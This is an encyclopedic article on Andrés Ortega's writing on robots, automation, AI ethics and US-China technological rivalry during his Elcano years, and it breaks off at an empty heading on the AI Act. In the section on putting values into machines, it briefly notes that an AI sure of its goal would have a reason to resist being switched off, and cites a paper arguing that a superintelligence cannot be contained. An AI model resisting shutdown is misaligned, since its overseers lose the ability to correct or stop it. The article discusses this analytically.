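# Andrés Ortega on robots, artificial intelligence and geopolitics: the Elcano years

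## Andrés Ortega, the Elcano Royal Institute and the idea of geotechnology

Andrés Ortega Klein (Madrid, 1954) is a Spanish journalist and analyst who writes about international politics and, since the mid-2010s, increasingly about how technology affects it. His main works on the subject date from his years at the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid. They are a book on robots, a long paper on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of rivalry between powers, and a study of the technological race between the United States and China.

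Ortega worked in journalism and government before turning to technology. After a degree in political science in Madrid and a master's in international relations at the London School of Economics, he worked for the daily *El País* as a correspondent in London and Brussels and as a columnist and editorial writer. The biography on the Elcano Royal Institute's page *Andrés Ortega* also lists a post in 1989 as adviser to the foreign minister. He then headed the policy unit in the Spanish prime minister's office twice, from 1994 to 1996 and from 2008 to 2011. According to the page *Andrés Ortega* at The Globalist, an online magazine that carries his columns in English, he edited the Spanish edition of *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine on international affairs, from 2004 to 2008. The same page lists him at Elcano from 2014 to 2022, working on technological change and global governance.

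Ortega is no longer a senior research fellow at Elcano, though some pages, including the Global Solutions Initiative's *Andrés Ortega*, still describe him as one. Elcano's biography calls him a "Former Senior Research Fellow", and he is not among the 45 people on the Elcano Royal Institute's *Experts* page, which lists the current team. He has been an independent writer since 2022, so his later opinions do not come from Elcano.

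### Elcano and its backers

Elcano is a private, non-profit foundation, founded in 2001, that studies international affairs and Spain's place in them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its intended readers as political office-holders, the heads of public and private institutions, and the wider public. It is small for its reputation. Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria 2025* (2026), its annual report, gives an income of 5.6 million euros, 77% of it private and 23% public, and 326 publications a year.

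Elcano's funders sit on its board. The ministries of foreign affairs, defence, culture and economy hold seats by statute, according to the official gazette, BOE (2024). The heads of large companies also have seats, including those of the telecoms operator Telefónica, the defence and technology firm Indra, and the Spanish branches of IBM and Amazon. Former prime ministers are members too, such as Felipe González and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, whose policy unit Ortega had run.

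Elcano says it is independent of both the government and the companies that finance it, but acknowledges that both take part in its "day-to-day functioning". In its accounts for 2021, when Ortega was a fellow, Real Instituto Elcano (2024) listed Telefónica and IBM among the corporate trustees in its band of 150,000 to 250,000 euros. Telefónica's foundation also publishes the magazine TELOS. Ortega sat on its advisory committee and curated an exhibition on robots, *Nosotros, robots*, at the foundation's Madrid venue in 2018 and 2019, as TELOS noted when announcing a debate in which he took part. He therefore gave advice on networks, platforms and regulation while connected to ministries and firms that had interests in all three, though none of this shows that a funder altered anything he wrote.

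### Columns, working papers and policy papers

Ortega regularly wrote short columns for Elcano in a series called *Global Spectator*. The institute's archive of the series shows that one of the first, on the Ukraine crisis, appeared on 11 March 2014. Elcano credits him with 313 articles in all, or about three a month over eight years. A writer working at that pace can read, select and comment but has no time to collect data.

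Elcano's shortest format, the "expert comment", has 1,000 to 1,500 words. Its "analyses" have about 3,000, and its working papers have 12,000 to 15,000, with footnotes and a bibliography. One of Ortega's analyses, on technological cooperation between Spain and China, is dated 24 September 2018 in European Sources Online's catalogue *Ortega, Andrés*. Near the end of his time at Elcano, in August 2022 according to the institute, Ortega and Raquel Jorge Ricart published a working paper on the digital side of four southern European countries' recovery plans.

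A policy paper is built around recommendations. García García's *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025), for example, opens with a summary and four chapters on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its effects on industry and on the rivalry between China and the United States. It ends with a chapter on European policy and a list of recommendations for the EU.

These formats support different kinds of claim. A column can draw attention to a development early and record a dated judgement that others can check later, but it is too short to show that a trend exists. A working paper has notes that let readers trace each claim to its source, and room to compare many documents. It is therefore useful for establishing what governments and companies have declared, though much less so for finding out whether they act on it. A policy paper can show that a proposal is coherent and fits the known facts, but finding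 out whether it would work takes trials and experience.

In all of them, Ortega takes his figures from other people. He ran no surveys, built no datasets and tested no machines. When he gives the share of jobs at risk or the size of a country's research budget, the number is only as reliable as the study it comes from. His own contribution is to choose the figures and draw conclusions from them.

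The column *A Contract to remedy the web* (2018) discusses the "Contract for the Web" that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had just proposed at a conference in Lisbon. Under the contract, governments would keep the whole internet open to everyone and respect privacy, companies would make access affordable and protect personal data, and citizens would keep discussion civil. Ortega takes most of his diagnosis of the web's problems from a report by the World Wide Web Foundation. More than 90% of searches went through Google, and more than half of cloud services ran on Amazon. About 80% of Europeans were online, compared with 22% of Africans, and men were 33% more likely than women to have access.

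Berners-Lee presided over that foundation, so the evidence for the remedy comes from its sponsor, and the column offers little other evidence apart from an American opinion poll. About 60 companies had signed up, including Google and Facebook, but Ortega observes at the end that enforcing such principles is much harder than agreeing on a list of good intentions. This is his own contribution and the most useful point in the piece, since a text without enforcement binds the dominant companies to very little. However, he does not compare the contract with any earlier voluntary code, so the point rests on his judgement as an experienced observer.

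In the letter that opens the annual report, Elcano's president, José Juan Ruiz, cites research in which policymakers were over 65% more likely than a control group to adopt a recommendation when it came from a source on their own ideological side. When the source was on the opposite side, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. If that is right, the attention a think-tank paper receives in ministries is weak evidence of its quality, and Ortega's papers have to be judged on their sources and reasoning.

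### From small groups to great powers

The thinking that led Ortega to geotechnology began with groups much smaller than states. He set out the argument of his book *La fuerza de los pocos* ("The Power of the Few", 2007) in English in *The power of the few*, an essay for the website openDemocracy. Satellite television, the internet and mobile phones allow people with a common interest, faith or grievance to find one another over any distance, without a party, church hierarchy or national broadcaster to put them in touch. A minority scattered across many countries can therefore act together and reach a worldwide audience.

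Ortega adds that people who choose their own news encounter fewer surprises, which hardens the identity that brought them together. The same technology thus makes cultures look more alike but also fragments them. He argues that because nobody was governing globalisation, small groups were filling the gap.

His main example comes from Spain. Between the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004 and the general election three days later, text messages ending in "pass it on" helped bring people into the streets. Phone messages had also helped the movement that overthrew the Philippine president Joseph Estrada in January 2001. Ortega counts religious movements as examples too, from Islamist preachers on satellite channels to American televangelists on local Spanish stations.

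The cases show that small groups could organise faster and further than before. But nearly all of them are successes, so they don't show how often similar attempts failed. Ortega himself gives some of the counter-evidence, noting that in Madrid the new media supplemented the old ones without replacing them, and that Ayatollah Khomeini's taped messages had helped to prepare the Iranian revolution of 1979, well before the web existed.

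Twelve years later, his attention had moved to the large players. In *Gobernanza digital*, a 2019 essay for TELOS, Ortega observes that Facebook, with almost 2.2 billion users, had more people than any state, and suggests that some platforms count as private superpowers. He writes that digital tools can make governments more open and let citizens take part in decisions, but that they also give the Chinese state the means of close social and political control. He does not exempt democracies, citing the case of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence. He concludes that the political use of technology matters more than the technology itself.

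A March 2021 column covers a darker case, the coup in Myanmar. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's summary, the army used advanced imported technologies "in pursuit of its opponents". In Myanmar, connectivity strengthened the soldiers, whereas in the 2007 argument it had mostly strengthened people outside government.

In a September 2019 interview with Palacios (2019) for the Peruvian newspaper *Perú21*, Ortega said he now worked above all on the impact of technology on society and geopolitics, which he called geotechnology. He said it was "determining the world" through the confrontation between China and the United States over who would dominate technology in the coming decades. This description is very broad because it takes in society as a whole. In his writing on AI and on China, geotechnology has a narrower meaning, the effect of technology on power relations between states.

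Ortega was not alone in using the word "geotechnology". Months before the interview, TELOS had given the central section of its issue 110 to *geotecnología*, with articles by five other authors, while *Gobernanza digital* appeared elsewhere in the issue. The magazine's editor, Zafra (2019), introduced the section with the claim that the new cold war is technological. Ortega had already made the cold war comparison in a column of 20 February 2018, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *China* page lists as "A global Cold War over Artificial Intelligence". He made geotechnology the heading for several years of work, and by July 2020 he was writing in The Globalist about the "geo-technological fallout" of India's quarrel with China over the video app TikTok.

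Geotechnology is a loose concept. It marks out a field of questions but offers no way to measure how much of a state's power rests on chips and algorithms and how much on population, wealth or arms. In the *Perú21* interview, for example, Ortega expects China to gain ground, first because of its large population and then because of the level it has reached in technology and research.

Ortega has stated the thesis with varying strength. According to a summary of a later interview, Edgeryders' *On Digitalisation, Industrialisation and loss of jobs during transitions between systems*, he concluded that technology is "the true power-holder and game-changer" of the age. That is hard to reconcile with the TELOS essay, which puts political use first. In the essay's version, which is easier to defend, technology expands what states, companies and small groups can do, and politics determines which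 of those things they do.

In that more modest form, the idea has become common in Spanish strategic analysis. Torreblanca's *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* (2026), which the defence ministry published in May, treats technology as a structural variable of international power and stresses that private companies now provide infrastructure that states depend on for their security.

### Terms and texts

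Several terms recur in Ortega's writing and in the debate around it. Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software, with or without AI. Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of technological and commercial ties between rival economies, above all the United States and China. Techno-authoritarianism is authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home or abroad, as the army did in Myanmar.

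The other three concern Europe. Strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act in security, trade and technology without depending on another power. Digital sovereignty, which Ortega also calls "technological sovereignty", is the ability of a state or the EU to control the data, networks and technology it depends on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, which also binds foreign firms that handle the data of people in the EU. The law fits a contrast Ortega drew in the Edgeryders interview between China, where the government controls data, the United States, where companies do, and the EU, which gives more weight to the individual.

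Two shorter texts, on Spain and on European digital sovereignty, supplement Ortega's study of the US-China race. The main works, and the pieces that lead up to them, are by date:

- 2007: *La fuerza de los pocos*, book on technology and the global reach of small groups.
- 2016: *La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The Unstoppable March of the Robots"), book on robots and work. Elcano and TELOS both give this year; The Globalist gives 2017.
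- November 2018: *A Contract to remedy the web*, column.
- 2019: *Gobernanza digital*, magazine essay.
- January 2020: working paper on the geopolitics of AI ethics.
- 2020: study of the technology race between the United States and China and of Europe's place in it.

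## The 2016 book on robots and its argument about work

Ortega wrote *La imparable marcha de los robots* (Alianza, 2016) for general readers. The 288-page book surveys the state of robotics and its likely effects on jobs, health care, war, morals and personal relationships. This account of the book is based on reviews, interviews and Ortega's own articles.

### From helping workers to replacing them

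*La imparable marcha de los robots*, Salvador Otamendi Fudio's review in Nueva Revista of the book of the same name, sets out the book's argument. The machines of the first industrial revolution performed simple functions, but today's can perform complex ones and improve by trial and error. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and comes to favour the actions that scored well, so engineers no longer have to write every improvement themselves. Earlier inventions such as the wheel and the compass saved people effort but never let them give up certain jobs completely. Robotics might, so its purpose shifts from helping workers to replacing them.

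The last step is the weakest, because a machine that can perform a complex task may still be unable to do the rest of the job. Miguel Otero-Iglesias, a colleague of Ortega's at Elcano, made this point while discussing the book in *La revolución digital y el futuro del trabajo* (2017). He wrote that judges and carers for the elderly will use machines much more, but that their work also involves value judgements and delicate, varied tasks that machines cannot take over as a whole. He therefore doubts the common claim that half of all jobs will disappear. The review quotes Atsushi Yashuda, who directed robot policy at Japan's economy ministry, as saying that robots are meant to do what people cannot. Yashuda's job was to promote robots, so his reassurance is not worth much as a forecast.

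Ortega supports his claim that the new economy needs fewer people by comparing two American industries. In 1990 the three largest companies in Detroit, the centre of American car-making, had revenues of 250 billion dollars, a market value of 36 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 the three largest in Silicon Valley had almost the same revenues, 247 billion, and a market value of 1.09 trillion, but employed 137,000 people, about one ninth as many.

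The contrast is striking but provides little evidence about robots. It compares car makers with firms that sell quite different things, counts only the companies' own employees (excluding suppliers and contractors), and does not adjust for 24 years of inflation. It still shows how much market value a firm can now reach with a small workforce, which matters more for inequality than for total employment.

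Productivity figures also fit the book's thesis poorly. Otero-Iglesias cites OECD data showing that productivity had been weakening since 1970 in almost every developed country, whereas output per hour should rise quickly if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. He suggests that statisticians may be missing the gains from cheaper and better products, or that the new technology may have stayed within a few leading firms. In the second case, many small Spanish companies would have felt little of the change by 2016.

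The review leaves open who will suffer most. People with little schooling seem most at risk, because machines take over repetitive and manual work first, but the middle classes may be exposed too. Ortega is more certain that few countries or companies had a full plan for the economic and moral consequences. Spain sold some robot components but was far behind Japan, and its schools still trained pupils for the economy of the past.

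### A contract that ends in implants

Ortega's answer is a new social contract based on cooperation between people and machines. Otamendi Fudio says it has "transhumanist" overtones and expects it to please some readers and drive others away. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The label fits the reviewer's account, in which the cooperation goes so far that technology absorbs its users.

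Ortega put the idea more bluntly to Palacios in Lima in 2019. He said that if people do not want robots to surpass them in many things, they will have to integrate robots into themselves. Implants would connect the brain directly to machines, so that people would carry in their heads what they now carry in a phone. He also expected genetic improvements, and thought the next revolution in robotics would come when it joined with biotechnology. He was less enthusiastic about the Silicon Valley hope of living forever by copying the mind into a computer, saying that an immortal species would be "another species", with another society.

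This is an incomplete answer to unemployment. An implant might help a worker keep up with a machine, but the employer could still prefer the machine if it were cheaper. Implants would also cost money, so people who already had good jobs would probably get them first. A social contract ordinarily settles what people owe one another, including who pays for those who lose out, but cooperation with machines leaves that question unanswered. Ortega took up the question in later texts.

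### Why Japan likes robots

Ortega uses Japan to show that fear of robots is not universal. He told Palacios that Shinto, the traditional Japanese religion, encourages people to see a spirit in things, including robots. In Japanese stories of the 1950s and 1960s, robots helped children and humanity, while Hollywood's robots were usually a threat. The Japanese also expect robots to help look after old people. He thought the fear in the West was now mainly about jobs.

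A 2017 European Commission poll, cited by Lahera Sanchez (2022), supports the last part for Europe. In it, 72% of Europeans agreed that robots and AI "steal" people's jobs, and in Spain the figure was 90%. More than six in ten Europeans still had a positive view of robots and AI.

The religious explanation is harder to accept. Ortega's list of the countries driving the boom in robots includes South Korea, the United States and Germany, none of which has a Shinto tradition. Demography is a simpler explanation. Japan has the oldest workers in the world, according to UnHerd, and its governing party resists mass immigration. Sanae Takaichi's government hopes that AI and robots will raise productivity instead. Where workers are scarce, robots threaten fewer people's jobs. Religion and popular fiction may still affect how people feel about a machine in the home, but Ortega offers no comparison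 that would separate their influence from that of an ageing population.

### Two figures and their sources

In the same interview, Ortega said that automation would remove 20% to 21% of jobs and that 65% of today's primary school pupils would go into jobs that do not yet exist.

He said only that the first estimate "is calculated". He named no study, country or period, so nobody can check it, and a range of one percentage point is far too narrow for an estimate of this kind. He had used much higher figures a year earlier. The brief on technology and development discussed below, which he co-wrote, cited work by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues that put 47% of American jobs and 57% of those in OECD countries at "high risk" of automation. These percentages measure how many jobs machines might be able to do, not how many will disappear, which also depends on wages, the price of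 the machines, the law and what customers want.

Such numbers can shrink considerably once new jobs are counted. Ortega later quoted a 2023 forecast by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, that 23% of jobs would change within five years. Among the 673 million jobs it covered, the Forum expected 83 million losses and 69 million new jobs, a net fall of 14 million, or 2%.

Ortega credited the 65% to the Forum as well, though he gave no report or method. The figure also circulated in the press as common knowledge. Catalonia Today's *The advent of automation* introduces it with "It is estimated". The 65% is the weaker of the two numbers because the children concerned will be working until the 2070s and the result depends on what counts as a new job. A nurse who works with a diagnostic program, for example, could be counted as having an old job or a new one. The figure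 supports Ortega's modest advice that people will have to keep learning all their lives, but that advice would be just as sound without it.

He also recommended studying science, mathematics, technology and engineering. But he told Palacios that programming would not become as basic a skill as reading, because it was being automated. That was a good prediction for 2019, and it weakens the case that technical training protects workers from automation.

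### Technological justice

Ortega addressed the people who lose out from technology in a policy brief written with Francisco Andrés Pérez for the G20, the group of large economies. The think tanks that advise the G20 published it as *Technological justice*, and Elcano's version appears in the January to March 2018 issue of Real Instituto Elcano's *Revista Elcano*. They define technological justice as a situation in which technology creates no new social gaps and helps to solve problems such as poverty. They apply the term, which others had used for inequality within a country, to inequality between countries.

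The main worry in Real Instituto Elcano's *A G20 agenda for technological justice* is that automation will close the route by which poor countries have grown rich. Those countries attract factories because their labour is cheap. Once robots and 3D printing make labour a small part of the cost, companies can bring production home, and the poorer country loses its industry before it has become prosperous. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this "premature de-industrialisation". In Brazil and India, manufacturing never employed more than about 15% of workers, and its share peaked when income per head was still below 5,000 dollars in Brazil and 1,000 in India.

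The Indian and Brazilian figures show early de-industrialisation, but not that robots caused it. By the brief's own account, cheap labour and the high price of machines still held back automation outside the car and electronics industries. Trade is another possible explanation. China had taken so much of the world's manufacturing that developing countries as a group had a record share of it, but the group shows a decline when China is excluded.

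The brief's list of remedies is long and uneven. It recommends open access to technology, digital teaching from an early age and public money for technologies that help the poor but earn too little to attract investors. It dismisses taxes on robots and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as "not workable at a global level", and favours taxing rents, the extra income that owners earn from a scarce asset or a dominant market position. This makes sense because a tax on rents needs no definition of a robot and would fall on a company that had replaced its staff with software. But the brief gives the idea a single line, with no rate, tax base or way to stop profits moving abroad. Ortega showed the same concern with distribution when he later complained that EU policy on AI neglected work and inequality.

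### Is the march unstoppable?

Javier Andrés and Rafael Doménech, professors of economics at the University of Valencia, dispute the premise in the book's title. The university summarizes the thesis of their book *The Age of Digital Disruption* as "there is nothing inevitable or inexorable in the advance of new technologies". They argue that every risk is also an opportunity for work that is more creative, easier to combine with family life and free of the most dangerous or routine tasks. In a paper on employment, they begin with the historical record, treat technological unemployment as an extreme scenario and then describe a future with both growth and jobs.

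The objection matters because the word "unstoppable" can make political choices look like facts of nature. The exhibition that Ortega curated went further than his book's title. Its guide, Fundación Telefónica's *Nosotros, Robots*, is written as if by the robots and tells visitors that humanity will have to learn to live with them because they are here to stay. If governments decide through taxes, labour law and schooling which machines are worth buying, humanity has more say than the guide suggests.

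Machines have so far created more jobs in the long run than they destroyed, which gives the economists some support. Otero-Iglesias accepts this but says nobody knows whether it will happen again. He also points out that workers with little training lose their jobs to machines and then lack the skills for the new ones. The total number of jobs can therefore rise while many displaced workers never recover. Ortega made the same point about skills in the Edgeryders interview, where he called it a problem of transition that had already begun.

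Ortega's best reply came during the pandemic, four years after the book. In *Por una pausa temporal vinculada al COVID-19 en la automatización*, Ortega and Federico Steinberg, an economist at Elcano, proposed slowing the spread of job-replacing technology for about two years, until the economy had recovered (Ortega and Steinberg, 2020). Governments, employers and unions would agree on the pause in each country and through the International Labour Organization, and would use the time to retrain workers with money from recovery funds. The pause would not apply to technologies that help people do their jobs better.

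The proposal can be reconciled with the book's title, though the two seem to conflict. The pair argued that without public action the market would speed up automation, since machines do not fall ill and customers had begun to prefer services without human contact. On this reading, no single company or worker can stop the march, and only a common agreement can slow it. Andrés and Doménech say something similar, which suggests that the disagreement is about how hard such an agreement would be to reach.

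No international pause followed, and one would have been very hard to carry out. The pause was to be voluntary, with no penalty for companies that ignored it, and those companies would have gained an advantage over the ones that complied. The proposal also depended on distinguishing technology that replaces workers from technology that assists them, which the two admitted is not always possible. For example, a program that lets one clerk do the work of three assists that clerk and replaces the other two.

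### Factories first, then offices

Robots displaced factory workers, as the book expected, but in modest numbers. In *AI*, a column for the Spanish website Agenda Pública, Ortega (2023) cites a study of the United Kingdom by Frey and two colleagues covering 1993 to 2015. It found that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered employment by half a percentage point. In a workforce of around 30 million, robots displaced 32,328 workers, about 50% more than the 21,109 displaced by manufacturing in China.

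One reason is that robots were concentrated in a few places and industries. Ortega and Steinberg reported that the number of robots installed each year rose by 20% between 2018 and 2020, using figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. China, Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany accounted for almost three quarters of the increase, and car-related production for half of it. But the federation published those figures in 2019, so the later part of the rise was a pre-pandemic forecast.

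Automation by software came after automation by robots and moved faster. Esteban Moro, a mathematician quoted by IHU (2018), already distinguished the robots of recent decades from a new wave based on algorithms and AI, which he thought might leave too little time to retrain people. He also described a "hollowing out" of the middle classes. In *De los algoritmos a los robots*, Dans (2023) observed that programs such as ChatGPT had overturned the usual forecast. Nearly everyone had expected dull, dirty and dangerous manual jobs to go first, but office and creative work now looked more exposed.

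The book's title and its examples from industry point to physical robots, which turned out to be the slower threat to jobs. But its claim that machines would learn complex functions without step-by-step instruction describes the software that came later, and its question about the middle classes proved to be the right one to ask.

In Spain, job losses from AI have yet to show up in the employment totals. According to Funcas' *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* (2026), the country ended 2025 with 22.46 million people in work, the most in its history, and unemployment fell below 10% for the first time since early 2008. Funcas, a research foundation, nonetheless estimates that AI will destroy between 1.7 and 2.3 million jobs over ten years. That is 8% to 10% of current employment, about half of what Ortega suggested in 2019, and new occupations will partly offset those losses.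 Record employment is evidence against the idea that machines would have shrunk the workforce by now. But the national total doesn't show what will happen over the next ten years, or which people have lost work and what they earn now.

Ortega had revised his view by the 2023 column. He defined automation broadly, to include programs as well as machines, and wrote that the best research looks at tasks rather than whole jobs. He also reported the World Economic Forum's finding that employers now expected less automation of manual labour and more of reasoning, communication and coordination, which he called "very middle class" abilities. He was no more optimistic than before. He thought steady employment might shrink or even disappear as people pieced together an income from tasks for several clients, and that good job figures could hide this. In Spain, for instance, the number of people in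 work had grown faster than the hours they worked.

Ortega ends the column by asking who will pay for the welfare state if wages bring in less tax, and whether it will have to be the machines and programs, "in other words, after all is said and done, capital?" In 2018 he ruled out a global tax on robots. The tax on rents he preferred then would also fall on capital, and would apply as easily to the owners of a chatbot as to those of a factory.

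## The 2020 paper on the geopolitics of AI ethics

By early 2019, governments, companies and professional bodies had put forward almost 90 sets of ethical principles for AI. That June, all the members of the G20, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, signed another. In *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, Ortega Klein (2020) tried to explain how governments with such different ideas of freedom had agreed so easily.

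Ortega argued that the agreement on AI principles was only in wording. Under most of the lists, AI should put people first, deserve their trust, respect their autonomy, avoid harm, treat everyone fairly and be explainable. A government can sign such a list without changing what it does. Ortega expected disagreements to surface once officials and engineers had to turn the principles into laws and software, and he thought the battle over those rules would be "intensely geopolitical". He also suspected that some regimes had joined in partly to shield themselves from criticism.

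Ortega draws much of this from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, whom he cites throughout the paper. Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the ethics initiatives had produced vague declarations and few specific recommendations, that principles do not turn into practice by themselves, and that an apparent consensus can hide deep political disagreement. He compared AI with medicine, where doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have old professional norms, tested ways of applying them and legal penalties for breaking them. AI developers have little of this. Ortega likewise remarks that software engineering has never counted as a profession with duties to the public, and adds that several studies found codes of ethics to have little effect on engineers' everyday decisions.

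Mittelstadt expected conflict among governments, industries and civil society, and Ortega added the rivalry among the United States, Europe and China.

### The proposals compared

Ortega concentrates on texts from states, international organisations and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He leaves out military uses and most company codes.

| Proposal | Who backed it | What stands out | Steps towards application |
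|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Expert group set up by the European Commission | Seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, accountability | Questions for companies to ask themselves; a trial phase until December 2019 |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 42 countries, including the United States | Five principles, plus advice to governments on research, data sharing and skills | Recommendations only |
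| G20 principles, June 2019 | All G20 members | Taken largely from the OECD text | A call for cooperation |
| "AI with American values", February 2019 | US government | Freedom, the rule of law, privacy and respect for intellectual property | Guidance from federal agencies; research on explainable AI |
| Beijing principles, May 2019 | Beijing Academy of AI, with the science ministry, universities and technology companies | 15 points on research, use and governance, including harmony between people and AI | A general principle on implementation |
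| Russian strategy, October 2019 | Decree by Vladimir Putin | Data stored in Russia, with priority access for the authorities | A promise to draw up ethical rules |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Several hundred IEEE contributors from six continents | Human rights, wellbeing and people's control of their own data | 14 technical standards and bodies to certify products |

The Beijing principles are closer to the European ones than one might expect. They include sufficient respect for privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and human rights. Russia is the exception, because its strategy barely covers ethics and includes a warning that too much regulation would slow the technology down.

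Ortega considers the IEEE's proposal perhaps the most complete, since it goes furthest towards application. The IEEE wants developers to identify the norms of the community in which a system will work, express them in a form a computer can use, and check whether the system's behaviour complies. An inspector can test a product against a technical standard but can hardly certify that it respects human dignity. But somebody still has to decide which community counts and what its norms are, and the IEEE cannot oblige anyone to adopt its standards.

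Comparing the texts shows convincingly that the principles are alike. It cannot show that the signatories would apply them differently, and the paper has few examples of how they are applied. There is a better example in Ortega's study of the US-China race, *La carrera entre EEUU y China*, which Elcano published in July 2020. Ortega (2020) explains that China has a privacy standard that gives citizens some control over their data, but this control yields to "information sovereignty", under which companies must store the data in China and open it to the government on request. A company operating there would have to hand over even European data, which the GDPR does not allow, so both sides can sincerely endorse privacy and still write incompatible laws.

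### Putting values into machines

The paper also discusses how a machine could follow ethical principles. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942, forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey orders that do not conflict with that rule, and let it protect itself only when this breaks neither rule. Asimov saw that the laws could contradict one another and added a fourth, against harming humanity. Ortega objects that the laws are written in human language, which a machine cannot execute directly, and that they rest on the assumption that the machine will never find a way around them.

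He then cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who replaced fixed commands with a single objective, to realise human values as fully as possible. The robot starts out uncertain what those values are and learns about them mainly by observing what people do. Because it is uncertain, it can take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was doing something wrong, whereas a robot that was sure of its goal would have a reason to resist. The weak point is the observation, since people often act against their own values and different people value different things.

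Ortega doubts that any such rules would hold for a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the brightest human minds. He relies on *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrián and colleagues, which argues from the theory of computation that no program can always tell whether running another program would harm people. If a program could do this, an engineer could give it a second program that performs a harmless calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. The first program's answer would then show whether the calculation ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

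This result rules out only a test that works for all programs. Engineers could still build a particular system that they can show to be safe, or refuse to run systems they cannot check. Ortega asks whether a superintelligence would need different rules and who would write them, but answers neither question.

His most practical example is a 2017 list of rules from the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. A self-driving car should damage property rather than injure a person. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must not choose between people by age, sex or build. It must also record whether the human or the computer was driving. Engineers can work with rules like these because each one specifies what should happen in a particular situation.

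### Whose values?

Ortega complains that few proposals apart from the IEEE's address where the values built into machines come from. Besides Shinto, which he had already used to explain Japanese attitudes to robots, he mentions Ubuntu, an African tradition which holds that a person is a person through other people. A designer who started from Ubuntu might give more weight to the community's interest in data and less to individual consent.

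Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher then at the University of Hamburg, supplies the argument behind these examples. He rejects the idea that peoples without liberal values cannot innovate responsibly. He points to *minben*, "the people as the base", a Confucian doctrine that makes rulers responsible for the people's welfare, though in a paternalistic way. He also finds it morally questionable to impose values from outside. But he concedes that including every tradition leaves no obvious way to decide which value should take priority when two conflict. He also concedes that few researchers have worked out what non-liberal foundations would require in practice.

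The argument is sound about traditions, but it is easy to misuse to defend governments. A duty to look after the people does not by itself justify watching them, and Confucian thinkers did not choose China's surveillance laws. Ortega, aware of the danger, calls China a digital surveillance state with a totalitarian ideology, but still wants to discuss ethics with it.

Ortega is less careful with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google in China, who describes the Chinese approach as "techno-utilitarian". Lee argues that China puts the greatest good of the greatest number before individual rights, and that Chinese consumers worry less about privacy. They accept facial recognition on supermarket trolleys, for example, and in classrooms to spot inattentive pupils. But consumers may only seem to accept a technology when they cannot easily refuse it, and Ortega offers no survey that would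 show whether they actually accept it.

### Who pays for the ethics

Ortega thinks some gifts for AI ethics do more to clean up the donor's image than to promote ethical AI. His examples include 350 million dollars from the investment firm Blackstone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 27 million from the Knight Foundation for a fund on the ethics and governance of AI. According to a *New Statesman* article he cites, Google had given 17 million pounds to the University of Oxford alone. By comparison, Germany, France and Japan put up an initial 7.4 million euros in 2019 for joint research on "human-centred" AI.

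Ortega's examples need correcting. The MIT money was a gift from Blackstone's chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, and paid for a whole college of computing. The Knight Foundation is a charity and was one of several donors to its fund. Ortega gives no case in which a donor changed a researcher's conclusions, but his modest recommendation does not depend on one. He recommends that people who demand transparency from AI also demand it from those who pay for research on AI ethics.

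His own paper falls short of that standard. He notes that Google and its AI company DeepMind supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute, and he introduces Mittelstadt, his main authority, as a member of that institute, but he never connects the two facts. He also praises proposals by IBM and Telefónica, both listed as corporate trustees in Elcano's 2021 accounts, without mentioning any connection to Elcano. The funding is no reason to dismiss Mittelstadt's criticism of vague principles, which is unflattering to the companies that publish them, but Ortega should have pointed out these links.

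### "Regulation is power"

The paper closes with the sentence "Regulation is power". In a footnote, Ortega credits the idea to Lorenzo Mariani and Micol Bertolini, who had written about the contest over 5G mobile networks. The section on regulation in the July study opens with the same phrase and the same credit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had published that half of the study in English on 13 January 2020, four days after the ethics paper, so the two texts are part of the same argument.

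The GDPR is Ortega's main evidence. Companies outside Europe had to comply to keep serving European customers, and Ortega reports that a growing number of countries, and the state of California, were borrowing from the law. A company may also find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run a separate system for each market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Despite this reach, Ortega admits that few people had noticed the GDPR in their daily lives.

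In the July study, Ortega writes that the EU cannot hope to be a regulatory superpower unless it becomes a genuine digital power. He does not explain why, and the GDPR seems to be a counterexample, since Europe's large market was enough to spread that law abroad even though Europe owned none of the big platforms. The claim makes more sense for a technology that Europe needs but others make, because European governments may then hesitate to enforce rules that delay new products or burden Europe's own few producers.

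The United States also makes rules for other countries. Ortega mentioned a 2019 order limiting business with the Chinese company Huawei, trade agreements that protect American technology companies from foreign regulators, and the Cloud Act, which lets American police and prosecutors demand customer data held abroad. He feared that Washington and Brussels would quarrel over their rules and leave a vacuum for China to fill. He wanted them to agree on shared foundations while keeping different but compatible laws.

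Ortega offered the EU-US Privacy Shield as a great example of such cooperation. More than 5,000 companies used it to transfer personal data across the Atlantic. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it on 16 July 2020, eight days after the date on Elcano's edition of the study, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Both sides had endorsed privacy and built a joint system, but the system failed over what privacy required. This is good evidence for Ortega's diagnosis but counts against his remedy, although the two sides agreed on a replacement in 2023.

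### The AI Act

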